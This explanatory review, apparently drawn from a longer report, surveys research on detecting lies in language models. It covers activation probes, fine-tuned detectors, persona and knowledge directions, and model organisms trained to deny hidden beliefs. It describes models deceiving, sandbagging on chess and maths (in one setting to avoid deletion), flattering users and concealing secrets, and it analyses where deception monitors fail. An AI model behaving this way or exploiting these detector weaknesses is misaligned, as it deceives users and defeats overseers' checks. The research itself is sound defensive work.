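In another example from Natarajan and colleagues, a prompt tells the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, even by omitting or playing down information. An airline executive then asks whether Boeing knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answers truthfully, but the probe flags the reply as deceptive. They suggest that the probe may flag truthful answers when the model's role calls for a lie.

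A simpler explanation is that the probe may be responding to the instruction to mislead. Each training statement appears twice with the same wording, and the labels record only which instruction the model received. Training therefore doesn't push the probe to distinguish a model that follows an instruction to mislead from one that ignores it. The Boeing prompt contains such an instruction, so it could raise the score of a truthful reply.

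### How much depends on the instruction pair

To find out which parts of the method matter most, Natarajan and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write 57 pairs of instructions. Sixteen pairs target kinds of deception from a published taxonomy, such as white lies, bluffs, concealment and forgery. Seven are controls for behaviours such as joking and role-play, and the other 34 vary the wording of the general contrast between honesty and dishonesty.

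They then trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different combinations of instruction pair, factual statements, layer and choice of tokens. An analysis of variance measures how much of the difference in AUROC goes with each choice. If n_k probes use pair k and their mean AUROC is m_k, the share that the pairs explain is

share = Σ n_k (m_k − m)² / Σ (a_i − m)²

where a_i is the AUROC of each probe and m is the mean over all probes. The share would be 1 if all probes with the same pair had the same AUROC, and 0 if every pair had the same mean.

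| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Factual statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens used | 0.6% | 0.3% |

These shares depend on how widely the researchers varied each choice. They tried only three layers of Gemma, and a wider range might have accounted for a larger share. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect deceptive intent rather than the content of statements. But the results would be similar if the probes had learned other effects of the instructions, such as the model playing a dishonest character. Only the instruction differs between the two training classes, so changing the instruction should change the probe more than replacing facts about whales with facts about history.

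They also tested whether one pair could cover different kinds of deception. On ten test sets, the default pair had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single pair, which they chose using 150 examples from three of the sets, reached 0.721. When they picked the best of the 16 taxonomy pairs separately for each test set, the mean was 0.797. The improvement varied widely:

| Test set | Default pair | Best taxonomy pair for that set |
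|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of a false fact | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK, repeating a lie when challenged | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, lies about known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |

The default pair does little better than guessing on sandbagging here, although Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a high score with the larger Llama model. On lies about known facts, the pair tends to score honest replies as more deceptive than lies. Reversing its scores would give 0.626, so a large part of the improvement to 0.697 comes from correcting the direction. A developer would need labelled examples to know that the scores should be reversed.

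Picking the best pair after seeing the results inflates the mean of 0.797, because the winner ranks first partly by luck. Suppose 16 probes are equally good and their measured AUROCs differ only by independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest measured AUROC would then exceed the true value by about 0.09 on average. For comparison, the difference between 0.797 and 0.689 is 0.108. The real inflation is probably smaller than 0.09, because all the probes score the same replies, so their errors are correlated.

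Natarajan and colleagues respond with a test in which they know the kind of deception in advance. For each of the 16 kinds, they generated a synthetic data set by prompting the model either to deceive in that way or not to. The matching probe beat the probe trained on the default pair in 12 of the 16 cases. It ranked among the top three probes in eight cases, where random ranking would be expected to put it there in three. This supports matching probes to kinds of deception, but only when a prompt asks for the deception. The instructions used to train the probes also asked for deception, so success on the synthetic sets does not show that a matched probe would detect a model that chose to deceive without being asked.

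They also selected a probe on half of each original test set and evaluated it on the other half. The selected probe was the best of the 16 on the second half in 45% of cases, compared with 6% by chance. Which probe performs best on a given test set is therefore partly stable. To make use of this, a developer needs labelled examples of the relevant deception or a reliable guess about its kind.

Running all the probes together would avoid the guess but produce more false alarms. If 16 probes each flagged 1% of honest replies and their errors were independent, about 15% of honest replies would trigger at least one probe. The actual figure would be lower because many of the probes give similar scores, so there are effectively fewer than 16 distinct detectors. For instance, scores from the probes for evasion, exaggeration, forgery and white lies are closely correlated, while those from the probe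 for counterfeit evidence are less correlated with them.

### Fine-tuned lie detectors

A probe has only one weight for each entry of an activation, so a more flexible detector might generalise better. Hopkins and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning whole models to recognise their own lies. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of open models in 12 settings.

In one setting, the system prompt tells a model it will be deleted if its chess rating exceeds a limit, and the model picks a worse move than it otherwise would. In another, a star marks the correct answer in earlier examples. The model then chooses a starred wrong answer and gives a plausible explanation that doesn't mention the star. Other settings involve false statements about known facts, role-play, and sycophancy, in which a model abandons its own answer to agree with the user.

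Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 models on about 5,000 examples at a time. Each example was a transcript ending with a question such as "Did you lie?", which the model had to answer yes or no. Training on half of the lie types raised the AUROC on those types from 0.60 to 0.95, but the AUROC on the other half stayed between 0.70 and 0.75. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and neither longer training nor a mixture of more data sets closed the gap between the two halves.

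Detectors did transfer between some pairs of settings. Training on false denials of ability in an ASCII text task helped detect deliberately bad chess, where the model also understates its ability. Detectors trained on one form of sycophancy worked reasonably well on other forms. However, detectors trained on other kinds of lie almost never detected sandbagging, and training on factual lies did not transfer to role-play. Hopkins and colleagues found that surface similarity between settings predicted transfer better than their own categories of lie.

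Larger models often needed no training to detect lies. Qwen3-235B reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 when Hopkins and colleagues asked it about the transcript, while Gemma-3-27B ranged from 0.46 to 0.80 depending on the lie and the question. Models generally did better when asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than when asked whether they themselves had. But a transcript often contains the threat or instruction that led to the lie, so a reader may be able to spot the lie without access to the model's beliefs. The final labels came from another language model, GPT-5, which read the transcripts together with information about how each setting worked. Some of the agreement between the detectors and the labels may therefore reflect similar judgements by two language models.

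GPT-5's review changed about 25% of the original labels, many of them in the sycophancy category. Adding a user's opinion sometimes changed an answer at random, and the original labelling method counted each random change towards the user's view as a lie. GPT-5's labels were uncertain too. A human annotator checked at most ten examples per category, and the rate of agreement with GPT-5 ranged from 60% for games to 100% for sycophancy.

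Hopkins and colleagues give three possible explanations for the poor transfer. One is that a model may lack information about what caused its answer. A model that followed the star might produce its explanation by a separate process that has no information about the star's influence. It would then be inventing a reason rather than hiding the real one, and training could not teach it to report a cause it has no access to. This is consistent with the finding that even detectors trained on unfaithful explanations missed many of them.

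The other two explanations draw on the labelling problems that Smith and colleagues identified. If some of the lies are reflexes, the detector may learn only a pattern such as agreeing with the user. If the prompts changed the model's beliefs, the detector may learn to recognise a change of context.

### Lies that break transfer between probes

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that a model may have a general direction for truth even if probes transfer poorly. They trained linear probes for Llama-3.3-70B on five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fictional worlds, and ethics. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind and transferred well to the others. For example, the probe trained on definitions scored 0.99 on empirical facts. The probes also transferred to some existing tests of strategic deception.

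The detectors failed on two kinds of lie, with AUROCs of about 0.55. The first was sycophantic lying. Ying and colleagues asked the model multiple-choice science questions, then asked again after a user with impressive credentials had stated a preferred answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the reply as a lie. Each lie had a control in which the same user preferred the answer the model had already given.

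Ying and colleagues called the second kind expectation-inverted lying. The user tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and a true or false statement follows as its reply. They count the true statement as the lie because it violates what the user asked for. On the traditional definition, a true statement that the model believes is not a lie, whatever the user expected. A probe trained on these labels ranked ordinary statements in the wrong order, with an AUROC of about 0.28. This is unsurprising, since the labels reverse the usual link between falsehood and lying.

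Ying and colleagues also looked for a way to predict transfer from the probes' weights. The ordinary cosine between two sets of weights treats all directions in the activations equally, although the activations hardly vary along most of them. They therefore used a version weighted by the covariance matrix Σ of the test data, which records how the entries of the activations vary together:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √[(w_AᵀΣw_A)(w_BᵀΣw_B)]

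Two probes with weights w_A = (1, 1) and w_B = (1, −1) have an ordinary cosine of 0, so they appear unrelated. But if the first input entry has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 1, and the two don't covary, the weighted cosine is (100 − 1) / (100 + 1), or 0.98. The probes differ only in their weight on the second entry, which varies much less than the first, so they rank examples almost identically.

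Across pairs of data sets, the weighted cosine between the two sets' probes predicted almost perfectly how well a probe trained on one set worked on the other. Its R² was 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. This close fit is partly to be expected, because the weighted cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If the probe trained on the second set ranks that set's test examples nearly perfectly, a probe whose scores correlate strongly with its scores will rank them well too. The measure helps to explain why probes with apparently unrelated weights can transfer, but a developer can't use it to predict whether a detector will work on a new kind of lie, because calculating it requires a probe trained on labelled examples of that kind.

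### Joint training and concept erasure

Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the data sets together, and it performed about as well on each as the best individual probe, including on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies. A probe trained on one kind of truth can mix general directions with directions that work only for that kind. Joint training penalises directions that misrank examples from the other data sets, as adding negated sentences does in the two-entry example.

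Joint training could also succeed without a shared feature, by adding separate signals together, as the four-feature classifier did for attacks on named people and account break-ins. Ying and colleagues tested the joint probe on held-out examples of the kinds of deception it was trained on, so its success does not show that it would recognise a new kind.

To separate general directions from specific ones, they used concept erasure, which removes the information that a linear probe uses. If v is a direction of length 1, subtracting the activation's component along it gives

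h′ = h − (h·v)v

Removing a direction stops a probe from using it, and retraining the probe then shows whether other directions carry the same information. Ying and colleagues repeated this several times with probes trained on all the data sets. The first direction they found was between 85% and 100% accurate on every set. After removing the general directions and others that several sets shared, they still found directions that worked well for one set and hardly better than chance for the rest.

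They next erased the information about one kind of truth at a time and retrained probes on the others. The new probes still worked perfectly on their own kind, but each transferred only to some of the other kinds. The erased kind and the training kind both affected which transfers failed. In a mathematical model fitted to these results, directions shared by three to six kinds played a larger role than directions used by all kinds or by only one. The model was designed to favour explanations with few directions, so how many kinds share each direction is less certain than the overlap itself.

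*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) reports a similar result for lies. Repeatedly removing linear directions weakened the signal but did not uniformly eliminate it, which suggests the signal is partly spread across several directions. More flexible probes did not consistently outperform logistic regression, so a lack of flexibility is probably not the main reason for poor transfer.

A model's training can also change which lies share directions. The AUROC for transfer between sycophantic lies and four of the kinds of truth was 0.74 in the base version of Llama-70B and 0.62 in the chat version, which had received further training as an assistant. Qwen models had a similar gap, but only with a different setting for training the probes. A detector's coverage may therefore change when a company updates its model.

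A direction that helps detect deception may not be one the model uses. In the smaller Llama-8B, pushing activations along most of the specific directions made correct answers slightly more likely relative to incorrect ones, while pushing along the general direction did the opposite. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific ones, in which case a monitor could use it even though the model does not. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) likewise reports that being able to detect deception does not always mean being able to control it.

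### Separate features, narrow training or wrong labels

The case against a feature common to all deception is strongest for detectors of falsehood. Berger found that some open models reliably deceive with misleading statements that are not false, so a probe for falsehood cannot cover all deception, however well it is trained. An internal feature for the intention to mislead could still cover deception both with and without false statements. If a probe trained on one data set fails on another, such a feature may still exist, because the probe may have learned a different feature that worked on the training data.

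Narrow training partly explains why detectors do worse on unfamiliar kinds of deception. The probes that Al Zami and colleagues trained on single data sets had a mean AUROC of 0.732 on other sets. When they trained on all the sets except the one tested, the mean rose to 0.850. Because the tested set was left out of training, this result shows that variety can help with new kinds of lie, which testing a joint probe on familiar kinds cannot show. Hopkins and colleagues' fine-tuned detectors did not improve in the same way. However, those detectors answered a question about lying, while the probes read a direction in fixed activations, and the two studies used different lies. The results therefore do not establish that variety helps only probes.

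Wrong labels could account for some of the most striking failures. A model that changes its answer after hearing a physics professor's opinion may be giving the new answer sincerely, in which case a lie detector should not flag it. Llama-70B changed its answer in 8.5% of cases, and more often when it had been less confident in its original answer, as expected if it treated the professor's opinion as evidence. Ying and colleagues got similar results when they kept only cases in which the model had been confident or correct at first, but a confident model can also defer to an expert.

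Labels do not explain every detection failure, however. Cooney and colleagues checked the hidden beliefs of their 13 models trained to lie, and detectors based on activations or answer probabilities still performed much worse on these models' lies than on lies elicited by prompts. Median balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies correctly classified, fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65, where 0.5 is chance. Training the models to lie may also have changed their activations in other ways, so this drop does not prove that the two kinds of lie lack a common feature.

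The results fit a model with several partly shared features better than one with a single feature for deception or a separate feature for every kind. If so, a detector trained on one false denial of ability can catch another but miss a flattering answer, and broader training helps it catch more kinds of deception, but not all. This explanation isn't enough to predict which kind of lie a detector will miss next. Two lies that look alike to a person may rely on different features in the model, and checking this with the weighted cosine requires labelled examples of both.

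## Lies that the wording does not reveal

A model that knows the answer to a question is lying if it replies "I do not know the answer", but a model that doesn't know the answer can give the same reply honestly. A classifier that reads only the reply must give both cases the same score. To do better than guessing, a detector needs other information, such as the question, the model's written reasoning or its activations.

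In one of the seven data sets in Liars' Bench, by Al Zami and colleagues, a model gets a hazardous multiple-choice question and an instruction to say only whether it knows the answer. In most of the lies, it denies knowing an answer that it has been shown to know. For Llama-3.3-70B, the set has 139 lies and 2,000 honest answers. The model denies knowing the answer in 125 of the lies and 135 of the honest answers.

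A rule that flags every denial therefore has a recall of 125/139, or 89.9%, and a false-positive rate of 135/2,000, or 6.75%. With ties counting half, the AUROC of any such yes-or-no rule is

AUROC = (1 + recall − false-positive rate) / 2 = (1 + 0.899 − 0.068) / 2 = 0.916

The rule uses no activations and no information about what the model knows. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on this data set may therefore have learned only to recognise denials.

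To remove this shortcut, Al Zami and colleagues also scored detectors on an identical-text slice, which contains only the cases where Llama's whole reply was "I do not know the answer." Of these replies, 78 were lies and 112 were honest. The rule that flags denials has an AUROC of 0.5 on this slice. However, the lies and the honest denials answer different questions, so a detector could still separate them by the questions' topic or difficulty.

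### Directions from role-play

Al Zami and colleagues tested a published method that needs no labelled lies. It finds a persona direction, the average difference between a model's activations when it plays deceptive characters and when it plays honest ones:

1. Have the model answer 30 questions in each role, such as a spin doctor or a fact checker, using five versions of the role's instructions.
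2. Have another language model judge the answers, and keep those that clearly fit the role.
3. Average the activations over the kept answers to get one list of numbers for each role.
4. Subtract the mean for the honest roles from the mean for the deceptive roles.

The result serves as the weights of a linear probe, which scores a new reply by its average activation.

The published method has eight deceptive roles and seven honest ones. Its deceptive characters control what they disclose, but none pretends to be ignorant. On Llama's hazardous questions, the published direction had an AUROC of only 0.593. Al Zami and colleagues added four roles that know an answer and deny it, such as an expert posing as a novice. They also added six honest roles, three that sincerely don't know and three that know and say so. The widened direction had an AUROC of 0.912.

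The improvement depended on the wording of the replies. A direction built from the ten new roles alone flagged 88% of the lies, 95% of the honest denials and none of the honest claims to know the answer. On the identical-text slice, the published, widened and new-role directions all had AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.73.

### Comparison with random directions

An AUROC of 0.72 is weak evidence of lie detection, because Al Zami and colleagues found that random directions can do as well. They scored the same replies with 1,000 random directions and recorded the range that contained the middle 95% of the AUROCs. On the identical-text slice, the top of this range was 0.733, higher than the AUROCs of all three persona directions. On the full set of hazardous questions it was 0.926, so even the widened direction's 0.912 was within the range.

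Random directions can score this well because activations vary much more along some directions than along others. Suppose nearly all the variation lies along one direction, which happens to separate the lies from the honest replies with an AUROC of 0.75. Almost any random direction has some component along that direction, so it will score close to 0.75, or close to 0.25 if it points the other way. A probe has to beat the scores of random directions, not just 0.5, before its score is evidence that it measures anything in particular.

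The choice of roles needs a similar control. Averaged over Llama's five data sets, the widened direction had an AUROC of 0.899, a gain of 0.101 over the published direction's 0.798. Al Zami and colleagues repeated the procedure with roles drawn at random from a large collection. The widened direction scored above the 97.5th percentile of contrasts between random roles, which was 0.814. But adding random roles to random contrasts often produced gains as large as 0.101, so the gain doesn't show that roles denying their knowledge were the right ones to add.

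### A direction for what the model knows

To lie by denying knowledge, a model must know the answer, so Al Zami and colleagues also looked for a direction that corresponds to knowing. Claude Opus wrote 60 general questions that Llama could answer and 60 questions about private, unrecorded details of real places, which nobody could answer. The researchers put each question in the benchmark's template and used the same denial of knowledge, in two wordings, as the model's reply. This gave 240 examples, half false denials and half true ones. The knowledge direction is the mean activation after the answerable questions minus the mean after the unanswerable ones. Both groups contain the same replies, so the direction cannot come from a difference in the replies' wording.

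They repeated the procedure with three other models. Gemma and Qwen had no ready-made identical-text slice, so the researchers built comparable ones, matching whole replies for Qwen and opening sentences for Gemma. The table shows AUROCs on these slices:

| Model | Lies / honest replies | Widened persona direction | Knowledge direction | Top of random band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 78 / 112 | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
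| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 494 / 729 | 0.760 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 435 / 128 | 0.518 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 34 / 85 | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The knowledge direction scored clearly above the random band on Llama and Mistral and narrowly above it on Qwen. It did not score above the band on Gemma, although 34 lies are too few for a firm conclusion. Mistral was also an exception to the finding about persona directions, because the published direction reached 0.784 there, above the band.

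Even on Llama, the direction may represent something other than knowledge. A text classifier could tell the answerable questions from the unanswerable ones 95% of the time, and 86% of the time for a second set written in matched pairs. The second set gave almost the same direction (a cosine of 0.99) and an AUROC of 0.796. But both sets contrast known facts with facts that nobody could know, whereas an honest denial in the benchmark concerns an answerable question whose answer the model happens not to know. An instruction-pair probe at the same layer reached 0.779 on the slice, which is not clearly worse. Al Zami and colleagues say their result is consistent with a direction for knowledge but does not establish one.

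They also tried a version of Llama that other researchers had trained to know the user's gender and deny knowing it. Its honest answers are also denials, such as denying that it knows some other fact about the user. A knowledge direction built inside this model had an AUROC of 0.861, while the random band reached 0.824. When the original Llama processed the same transcripts, the AUROC was 0.629, so the text alone does not explain the result. However, the equivalent test on Mistral gave 0.440, which is worse than guessing. These failures do not rule out detection in general, since another probe has separated honest from dishonest denials of a hidden goal when the wording was identical.

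### Few lies caught at a strict threshold

The widened persona direction did better on the whole benchmark than on identical denials. On Llama, its AUROC for transfer between data sets was 0.916, compared with 0.732 for probes trained on one data set. It also beat such probes on Mistral and Gemma, but on Qwen it scored 0.453 and the probes scored 0.559. Qwen had played its roles poorly, with only 28% of its answers judged fully in character. New instructions raised this to 69%, but the direction still transferred worse than the probes, so poor role-playing does not fully explain its lower score.

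Adding the persona and knowledge scores together helped on some models and hurt on others. The table shows recall when the threshold flags 1% of the honest answers in each data set, averaged over the data sets:

| Detector | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widened persona direction | 47% | 14% | 2% | 43% |
| Persona and knowledge directions added | 38% | 23% | 3% | 30% |

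The 47% on Llama was the best result for any of six detectors on any of the four models. It also depends on a threshold set using honest answers from each data set, and an operator would not have such answers for an unfamiliar kind of lie.

### When truth and the expected answer coincide

The knowledge direction controls for the wording of the reply, but a probe can also confuse the truth with the answer the model is about to give. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls the extreme case perfect aliasing. If the model answers truthfully in every training example, "the true answer" and "the answer the model will give" have identical labels, so training a probe for either one produces the same weights. Adding more data of this kind cannot show which of the two the probe measures.

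Jayabahu studied such lies with a game. The system prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1. A user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. Each prompt assigns new letters to the two values, so a probe cannot succeed just by predicting which letter comes next.

Suppose the first entry of an activation follows the bit, while the second follows the answer that the game calls for and varies three times as much. The last two columns show the scores of maximum-margin probes trained to detect a bit of 1:

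| Listener | Bit | Answer called for | Activation | Trained on allies | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 | (1, 3) | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 | (−1, −3) | −1 | −1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | (1, −3) | −0.8 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | (−1, 3) | 0.8 | −1 |

Training on allies gives the weights (0.1, 0.3), so the probe relies mostly on the expected answer. It is perfect on allies, but on rivals it ranks the bit backwards, with an AUROC of 0, and the expected answer correctly, with an AUROC of 1. These two AUROCs always add up to 1 because the two labels are opposites on rivals. Training on both listeners gives the weights (1, 0), because only the bit fits the labels in all four rows. Adding negated sentences to the training data fixes a truth probe in the same way.

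Jayabahu found this pattern in Gemma-2-9B after training it with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, a probe trained on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on rivals, averaged over three training runs. Probes trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 in all three runs, so a linear probe could still find the truth. Researchers who saw only the 0.006 might have concluded that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

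The repair may work less well in practice than it appears to. The probes trained on both listeners had about twice as many examples, and Jayabahu did not test equal numbers. The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may be detecting a retained copy of the prompt. In a harder version, the model has to work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. A probe trained on both listeners was at chance through layer 16 of an instructed Gemma model and reached 1.000 in deeper layers, which is evidence against simple copying. But none of the models tested on the harder version lied reliably.

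A probe trained on ally trials does not always invert on rival trials. Two reward-trained models learned to give every rival the same answer regardless of the bit, and probes trained on their ally trials had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 on rival trials. In another experiment, Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. For one wording, Jayabahu tested a probe trained on that prompt's ally trials and a probe trained on another prompt's. Both were perfect on held-out ally trials, but on the same rival trials the first had an AUROC of 0.080 and the second 0.986, so testing on truthful examples could not have shown which probe would fail.

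Instruction pairs have a related ambiguity, between a model that is lying and one that has merely received an instruction to lie. If a model lies at rate h under the honest instruction and at rate d under the deceptive one, and both are equally common, the two labels agree on a share of examples equal to

½[(1 − h) + d]

On trials where the deceptive instruction called for a lie, Llama-3.1-8B lied 11.8% of the time under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one, so labelling examples by instruction and by whether the model lied gave the same label 78.5% of the time. Gemma-2-9B lied 0% and 100% of the time, so its two sets of labels were identical. Jayabahu also trained instruction-pair probes on inserted replies that could not be lies because they stated no value for the bit. The probes still identified the instruction on new games and new wordings, with an AUROC between 0.66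 and 0.95. This supports the explanation that a probe may flag an honest spokesperson because the prompt contains an instruction to mislead.

Mixed training requires labelled lies, which developers may not have for a model that nobody has caught lying.

### Trained liars that may not be lying

Researchers can obtain labelled lies from model organisms, which are models they train to show a behaviour such as lying. Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, surveyed seven families of openly available model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said.

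Developers of three families had tested only behaviour, for example by checking whether a model performs badly unless the prompt contains a password. One team wrote that its models probably do not think of themselves as underperforming. Other developers had offered some evidence that their models held a belief. In one family, a model gives hints about a secret word that never appeared in its training data. But the model could have learned which hints to give without representing the word, in which case it hides nothing when it declines to say it.

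The strongest evidence came from models trained to know the user's gender and deny it, because their developers had tested whether the supposed belief affected other answers. Cooney and colleagues repeated this kind of test with new questions, such as translations whose grammar depends on the user's gender. One earlier model, trained to believe the user was female, assumed the user was male 23% of the time.

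Many earlier organisms were also versions of Llama-3.3-70B, which is unreliable at describing its own behaviour. Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary Llama model about four hidden habits that nobody had trained into it. Its answers falsely confirmed each habit on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, compared with at most 2.5% for two newer Qwen models. If a model cannot report accurately on its own behaviour, a false denial may be a mistake rather than a lie.

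Labels can be wrong even when nobody has trained the model to lie. Cooney and colleagues checked another Liars' Bench data set, in which models choose answers to hazardous questions. The questions come from the same source as those used by Al Zami and colleagues. A model trained without refusals gave answers that differed from the answer key for 34% of the samples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. Some of the samples labelled as lies may therefore be correct answers.

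### Thirteen models with checked beliefs

Cooney and colleagues trained seven types of organism on each of two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters, then dropped one of the resulting 14 models because it did not lie consistently. Four types have a hidden habit: avoiding help that could increase animal suffering, praising the work of Anthropic researchers uncritically, inventing citations about AI safety, or promoting themselves over rival models. Another type conceals a belief that the user is female, and another conceals a belief that the user is male. The seventh deliberately makes mistakes on mathematics questions asked in English.

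For each type, the researchers wrote a system prompt that described the behaviour and told the model to reason about it openly but deny it in its replies. They collected the model's responses to about 2,000 synthetic questions, mixed with ordinary trivia. Another language model made small corrections, and the researchers then trained the original model on the transcripts without the system prompt.

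In one example, a user asks the model for a French translation of a sentence about a trip to the bakery. The model reasons that the user is female and writes "je suis allée", with the feminine ending. When the user asks whether it thinks they are male or female, the model reasons that it knows but should deny it, and replies that it has no information. A model with no belief about the user's gender could honestly give the same reply.

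To check what the models believed, Cooney and colleagues discarded transcripts whose reasoning gave no clear sign of the belief. But the training could have taught a model to write about a secret without believing it, so they also tested two families of models on unfamiliar tasks. The gender models acted on the trained belief in 60% of cases for the older Qwen model and 78% for the newer one. The mathematics models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new questions. The researchers did not expect 100%, because the belief was relevant to these tasks but not always needed to complete them.

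### Four detectors on prompted and trained-in lies

For comparison, Cooney and colleagues built a set of prompted lies, called Varied Deception. It uses trivia questions that a model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, with 64 prompts that encourage lying and 64 that encourage honesty. They then tested four detectors:

- **Reasoning judge:** GPT-5.5 Pro reads the transcript, including the model's reasoning but not the system prompt, and rates from 0 to 10 how confident it is that the model is lying. A rating of 8 or more counts as a detection.
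- **Instruction-pair probe:** a probe in the style of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues.
- **Did-You-Lie probe:** someone asks the model whether it lied in its last message, and the probe uses the activation at its yes-or-no answer. The training examples include models that lied and confessed as well as models that lied and denied it.
- **Unrelated questions:** the model answers 50 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the possible lie. A logistic classifier uses the difference between the log probabilities of "yes" and "no" for each question.

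The last three use thresholds that flag 1% of replies to everyday instructions. The table compares their median results on prompted lies with those on the model organisms:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained in | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
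| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The instruction-pair probe still ranked many trained-in lies above honest replies, but its threshold hardly separated them. Cooney and colleagues also found that the code released by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set the threshold incorrectly. Correcting the error reduced recall on one role-play data set from 96% to 73.2%.

To test whether training caused the drop, Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary Qwen model the gender secret in its system prompt. The instruction-pair probe and the unrelated questions were still close to chance, with balanced accuracies of 0.50 and 0.51, so they fail on this kind of lie even without the training. The Did-You-Lie probe reached 0.85, which suggests that the training disrupted that detector.

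All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71 across 31 models. But these tests used only prompted lies, so the trend may not hold for lies a model learned to tell in training.

The reasoning judge was the only detector that stayed accurate on the model organisms, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. It had scored 0.97 and 0.95 on prompted lies from the two Qwen models. The comparison favours the judge, because the researchers kept only transcripts whose reasoning revealed the model's belief. This bias is hard to avoid, since researchers can only verify a lie if some method already exposes the hidden belief.

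Without written reasoning, the judge has much less evidence. Its balanced accuracy on prompted lies was only 0.53 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.60 for Gemma-3-27B, neither of which writes out its reasoning before replying. The judge may correctly identify a trivia answer as wrong, but the error could be an honest mistake rather than a lie.

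## Testing whether a classifier tracks the category

A rule that flags every denial of knowledge reached an AUROC of 0.916 on one set of lies, without information about what the model knew. A high score therefore doesn't show that a classifier detects the category its developers intended. Psychologists faced the same difficulty with tests of intelligence and anxiety, because nobody can observe either directly.

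### Construct validity

Construct validity is the extent to which the evidence supports treating a score as a measure of a concept, such as anxiety or harm. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in 1955 in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. An airline can check an aptitude test against how well its pilots later fly, but an anxiety test has no comparable outcome to check it against. Cronbach and Meehl proposed that psychologists work out what a theory of the concept predicts, such as which groups should score higher and what should change a person's score, and then test those predictions. If a prediction fails, the test or the theory may be wrong.

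Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach applied this framework to machine learning in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). They distinguish seven forms of validity, and an evaluator can check a classifier for each.

Face validity means the results look plausible. The evaluator can judge this by reading the highest-scoring texts. Shah and colleagues found "the" and "Halifax" among the top words of their weapons probe, which cast doubt on it. Content validity means the measure covers the whole concept. To check this, the evaluator lists the kinds of case in the category and makes sure the labelled data include them.

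A classifier has convergent validity if its scores agree with other measures of the same concept, such as human ratings or labels from a prompted language model. It has discriminant validity if its scores are unrelated to things that should not matter. To test this, the evaluator changes a text's format or wording without changing whether it belongs to the category, and checks that the score barely changes.

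Predictive validity means the score predicts something that wasn't used to build it. For example, an operator could check whether the users with the highest-scoring requests were later found to be preparing attacks. Hypothesis validity means the scores fit what researchers already have good reason to believe. For example, a false denial should score higher on a lie detector than a sincere one. Consequential validity concerns what happens when people act on the score. Sap and colleagues tested one such consequence by comparing how often a classifier flagged inoffensive tweets in two dialects.

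### Seven tests and their rival explanations

The table lists seven tests for classifiers of harm and deception, with the explanation of a good score that each can exclude.

| Test | What the evaluator does | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out kinds | Trains without one kind of lie or harm, then tests on it | The classifier recognises only the kinds in its training data |
| Word-count baseline | Trains a naive Bayes classifier on the same examples | Vocabulary alone is enough to pass the test |
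| Swapped content | Replaces the harmful content and keeps the sentence's form | The classifier responds to phrasing |
| Fixed wording | Compares lies and honest replies that have identical text | The classifier responds to the wording of the reply |
| Random directions | Scores the same examples with many random sets of weights | Almost any direction in these activations would do as well |
| Prompted model | Asks a language model to judge the same examples | A simple question does the job, so the new method adds nothing |
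| Label audit | Rechecks a sample of labels, including those the classifier matched | The classifier has learned to reproduce labelling mistakes |

A classifier that passes one test can still fail another. The probes in *False Sense of Security* were over 98% accurate on familiar datasets but flagged most of the swapped sentences. Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned lie detectors that lost much of their accuracy on kinds of lies left out of training.

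Not every direction that researchers have tested outperforms random directions. Llorente-Saguer scored harmful and harmless prompts with one random direction in each of 12 models and got AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.74. None was below 0.5 because Llorente-Saguer reversed the scores of any random direction that ranked the prompts backwards. The fitted harm directions averaged 0.982. By contrast, the persona directions that Al Zami and colleagues tested on identical denials did no better than the best random ones.

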